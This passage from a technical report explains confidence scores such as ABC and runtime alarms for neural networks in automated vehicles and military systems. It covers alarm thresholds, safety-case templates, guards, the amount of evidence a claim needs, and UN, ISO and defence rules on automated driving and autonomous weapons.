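An alarm threshold is a fixed score, but the false alarm rate at that score can change with the surroundings. SelfOracle's intended rate of 5% became 12% when the simulated weather changed. In the robot tests, a monitor that used the control network's internal activity had a target of 5% but raised false alarms on an average of 26.5% of successful attempts at new tasks. Even a modest change in the data can raise the rate, as when the movement monitor's rate rose from 5% to 7.25% on new attempts at familiar tasks.

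The share of bad inputs can also change. If clothing made up 0.1% of the pictures instead of 1%, ABC's threshold of 0.85 would be worthwhile only if M were at least 370 times F. In a harder environment, where bad inputs are more common, more frequent alarms may be justified. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that some monitors did save costs when the robots failed more often.

This is a problem for companies that expand into new places. Waymo's driverless cars, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Before connecting an alarm to the brakes in a new city, an engineer could run it silently while a human drives and measure how often it triggers.

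Adjusting the threshold until the old alarm rate returns would be risky. If a city's snow triggers more alarms because the network makes more mistakes in it, a more permissive threshold would silence correct warnings along with false ones. The engineer has to check what happened after each alarm, and look for failures that triggered no alarm, before deciding whether to change the threshold, retrain the network or keep the car out of the snow.

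## Confidence scores in safety cases for vehicles and military systems

A company that connects an alarm to a car's brakes must still convince a regulator or military buyer that the network, alarm and fallback are safe enough together. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A confidence score can help by triggering the alarm, but the company then needs evidence that the score works.

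### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues, who wrote their templates at the British safety consultancy Adelard, build a safety case from three kinds of material. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The car is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. For a camera network with an alarm, the narrower claims might be:

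1. The network makes a dangerous mistake at most once per 1,000 km.
2. The alarm catches at least 90% of these mistakes in time.
3. The fallback prevents harm after at least 95% of correct alarms.

The share of dangerous mistakes that still cause harm would then be

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

That is one harmful mistake per 6,900 km, so the alarm makes the car about seven times safer, not counting accidents that false alarms cause. With a perfect fallback it would be ten times safer, but that is still far too little if the network is poor.

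Each step in the argument needs a "side claim" that justifies it. Here, it would have to justify multiplying the two percentages. If the 95% was measured on a dry test track and most of the network's mistakes happen in snow, the calculation is wrong even though both figures are correct.

Engineers using the templates must also write down reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, such as a trial in which the alarm caught only 60% of mistakes. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example if all the trials took place in summer. Engineers then add evidence, narrow the claim or change the design until the doubt no longer matters. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for combining the remaining doubts into one figure are a research topic, and they expect most assessors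 to use judgement.

"Confidence" often has a different meaning in a safety case. One sample claim in the templates is that a detector correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria "with confidence 60%". The 60% describes how strongly the test results support the claim and is separate from the scores the detector gives individual traffic lights, which could all be 0.99.

### The three guards

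A neural network is hard to prove safe, so the templates put a simpler monitor around it. The monitor has guards that detect trouble and recovery functions that respond to it.

| Guard | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Whether the surroundings are ones the network can handle | A light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark |
| Health | Whether the network is struggling with the current input | ABC |
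| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within known limits | A lower maximum speed in bad weather |

An environmental guard for subtler changes might use a confidence value that the network learns during training. The network outputs a value c along with its prediction P, and the training program moves the prediction towards the correct answer T before measuring the error:

adjusted prediction = c × P + (1 − c) × T

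If the network gives the right label a score of 0.4 and sets c to 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.7, so the network receives a smaller penalty. A separate penalty for low values of c stops it from setting c to 0 every time. Bloomfield and colleagues think engineers can use c to detect unfamiliar conditions, but they warn that c isn't a probability and that engineers must find a new threshold whenever the network changes.

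They assign ABC only to the health guard, because an unfamiliar input can have a stable answer. They also argue that a confidence value computed as part of the prediction is probably too similar to the network to check it, and they present ABC as a separate check that requires no changes to the network.

However, ABC isn't very independent either, because it takes its attributions and its labels for the altered copies from the network it is supposed to check. The network's mistakes can therefore carry over to the copies. In the templates, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against this kind of common-cause failure, in which one weakness disables both the sensor and its guard. Their main example keeps machine learning out of the guards because a guard needs stronger assurance than the sensor, so an ABC guard doesn't fit that design well.

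The recovery functions in the templates range from a brief course correction, through reduced speed and a temporary stop, to abandoning the journey. Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these functions so that engineers can test them with established methods.

### Doubts about an ABC guard

The claim that ABC gives a conservative estimate of conformance depends on the assumption that the attributions are accurate, which Bloomfield and colleagues say "would need to be justified". Even justifying that assumption would not be enough, because ABC overstated the network's stability in the earlier weighted-sum counterexample, where the attributions were exact.

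They also write that ABC needs no more testing or calibration when engineers retrain the network. This is true of the calculation, but the alarm threshold does need it, because the right value depends on the network and its images.

The templates list many possible defeaters for monitors. The table applies five of them to ABC and gives evidence that an assessor could ask for.

| Doubt | Why it matters for ABC | Useful evidence |
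|---|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the score sufficiently | The published tests used digits, general photographs and face videos | Recall and false alarm rate on images from the system's own camera |
| The guard is too slow | Each score requires many runs of the network | Timing on the vehicle's own computer |
| The guard is too sensitive | Needless braking can cause accidents | Simulation of the whole vehicle at the measured alarm rate |
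| The sensor and guard share a weakness | ABC relies on the network it checks | The share of the network's errors that have a high ABC |
| The guard goes out of date | Retraining and new surroundings change the scores | Repeated tests after each update or move |

An attacker could also craft inputs that push the confidence value out of its allowed range so that the vehicle slows down or stops, which Bloomfield and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack. Against ABC, this is probably easier than the attack described earlier, because the attacker only has to make the label unstable rather than produce a wrong label that looks stable.

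### How much evidence a claim needs

The sample claims in the templates show how far typical test results are from what a safety case needs. Records of 110 disengagements (when a human took over from the software) in 1.4 million miles let engineers claim, with 95% statistical confidence, a crash rate of at most 89 per million miles. The rate for conventional cars in the United States is about two. The limit of 89 is probably far too high, since it seems to count every disengagement as a crash, but engineers can't claim much less without further evidence.

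Combining several sensors can support a stronger claim. If five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote among them has a precision and recall of 0.991. But sensors trained on the same data may all miss an object that the data didn't include, and then voting doesn't help. A monitor that combines ABC with the softmax score may have the same problem, since both come from one network.

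Engineers need examples of failure to support a claim about an alarm's recall, and these can be scarce. To be 95% sure that an alarm catches at least 90% of failures, they need to see it catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. For a recall of at least 99%, they need to see it catch 299 out of 299. These figures assume that the failures are typical of those the system will meet and independent of each other, so ten failures in the same patch of fog provide little more evidence than one.

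### The Army's plans for ABC

Three of the eight inventors of ABC worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Jha and colleagues acknowledge a cooperative agreement with the laboratory and a contract under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, along with support from the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Assured Autonomy explored safety cases that update while a system operates, which would move some certification work from the design stage to everyday use. A confidence score for each output would suit such a safety case because it provides new evidence as the system runs.

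The U.S. Army Research Laboratory announced the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric on 30 March 2020 in *Army researchers measure reliability, confidence for next-gen AI*. Brian Jalaian, one of ABC's inventors, said that it would apply to command and control, precision fire and decision support systems, and that the Army could add it as an extra block to many of its image-recognition algorithms.

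A wrong score has very different consequences in these uses. In decision support, a low score can prompt an analyst to look at an image again, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. In precision fire, the score might determine whether a weapon continues an attack, so a high score on a wrong target could kill people. The announcement includes no test results for any of the three uses. It mentions continuing work with the Army's test and evaluation community on software to measure the confidence of various algorithms. The software is containerized, so it runs the same way on different computers.

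The funding is well documented, and researchers have demonstrated ABC on stored images and videos, but there appears to be no public record of its use in a fielded vehicle, weapon or command system. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, an online research collection, lists the paper by Jha and colleagues, but the entry contains only the abstract and publication details. The Army may use ABC without announcing it, but an outside assessor can't count undisclosed use as evidence.

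Later work in the same research alliance was broader. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) describes methods for managing uncertainty in systems that combine data from many sensors, but does not mention ABC. One intended use was aided target recognition, in which software helps a person find and identify targets.

### Rules for automated vehicles

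Safety cases are now central to international rules on automated driving. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel texts, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements:

- **Global Technical Regulation 26** falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each member is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or to explain why it can't, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out.
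- **UN Regulation 185** falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals that members recognise in each other's countries. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object.

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the rules' start date, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

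The draft that NHTSA published for comment covers how the system drives and interacts with its users, how the manufacturer manages safety and testing, the safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* says the safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, so it has the same basic structure as the Adelard templates. A June 2026 proposed amendment, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using a fallback, relying on redundant or diverse systems, or removing some functions.

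The rules don't set one performance figure that every vehicle must reach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle safety researcher, calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore use ABC, a deep ensemble or a monitor without any confidence score, as long as the evidence supports the safety case.

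In-service monitoring under these rules collects evidence from a fleet over months, while a runtime monitor has to react within seconds. The European Commission presented possible indicators for fleets at an October 2026 meeting, according to a summary by the regulatory archive GlobalAutoRegs. In a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision reached 0.832. A manufacturer could record low-confidence alarms in the same way and check whether they become more frequent before crashes do.

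Officials are still working on problems that matter for confidence scores. Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model makes it hard to see why the car acted as it did or to find the cause of an accident. Attribution maps can easily mislead an investigator trying to explain a crash, as the watermark experiment showed.

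The other problem is handing control to a human. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed that warnings escalate if the user does not respond, and that the car bring itself to a safer state if there isn't enough time for a handover. The Uber car in Tempe alerted its operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact, and a handover that late would not be acceptable under this proposal.

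GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the driver of a partly automated car fails to take over, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimizes risk and be able to change lanes to do so. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

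Driver assistance has separate rules because it never replaces the driver. According to an official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. A low confidence score in such a car can prompt a warning, but the driver should already be watching the road.

Industry standards take a similar approach to the UN rules. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, as an example of a standard that sets goals and calls for a structured safety case. TS 5083, ISO's specification for automated driving, includes a description of the safety case (ISO, 2025). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough, as when a camera's neural network misreads a van in heavy spray. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A confidence score could provide evidence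 under any of these standards, but none requires ABC or any other particular score.

### Military policy and testing

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also focuses on outcomes. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its commander's intended limits must stop or request further input from an operator. A low confidence score could be one reason to stop, but the directive doesn't require one.

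The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI lists reliability as one of its five principles and calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how defence teams should put the principles into practice. These documents don't prescribe a confidence method either.

Human judgement is useful only if the operator understands what a score means. An operator might mistake an ABC of 0.9 for a 90% chance that the target is correct. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, argues that the critical question is often whether people and machines together can adapt to a changing environment, not whether the AI model is reliable on its own. A military test should therefore include operators and measure whether the score improves their decisions.

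*Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (National Academies, 2023) describes a 2022 workshop on AI in command and control, where participants discussed how the Army defines success, how it measures progress and what gaps remain.

### Public roads and battlefields

A large fleet makes some evidence easy to collect. The earlier example required 83 hours of normal driving without a false alarm to support a rate of 0.001% per one-second window. A fleet of 83 cars could complete that in an hour, but an hour in one city would provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate in winter or in other countries.

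Problems that are rare for one car can also be common across a large fleet. The Straits Times cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If each drove for one hour a day, a false alarm rate of 0.001% would produce about 108,000 false alarms a day. The cars would also share software, so one undetected weakness could affect all of them at once.

A military force has fewer vehicles and may have no recordings of the enemy's newest equipment. The enemy can also deliberately change the conditions. The Army Research Laboratory's 2021 announcement mentions destroyed platforms, cut communication links and sensors infiltrated by an enemy to supply false data. If the link is down, a vehicle can't ask a distant operator about a doubtful target, so a fallback that works on a city street may be unavailable.

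Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the Adelard templates for a defence laboratory, but their monitor template does not cover the definition of the adversary or the human role in taking over, which they consider important. A military safety case would need to add both.

Because military data is scarce, a score that works without training data, such as ABC, is more attractive to a military buyer than to a carmaker. The buyer still needs images to set and test the alarm threshold. In the Air Force experiment, a new sensor and viewing angle reduced accuracy to about 25%. An enemy could cause a similar change with new camouflage, and the military might have to rely on the old threshold until it had collected enough new images to test it.
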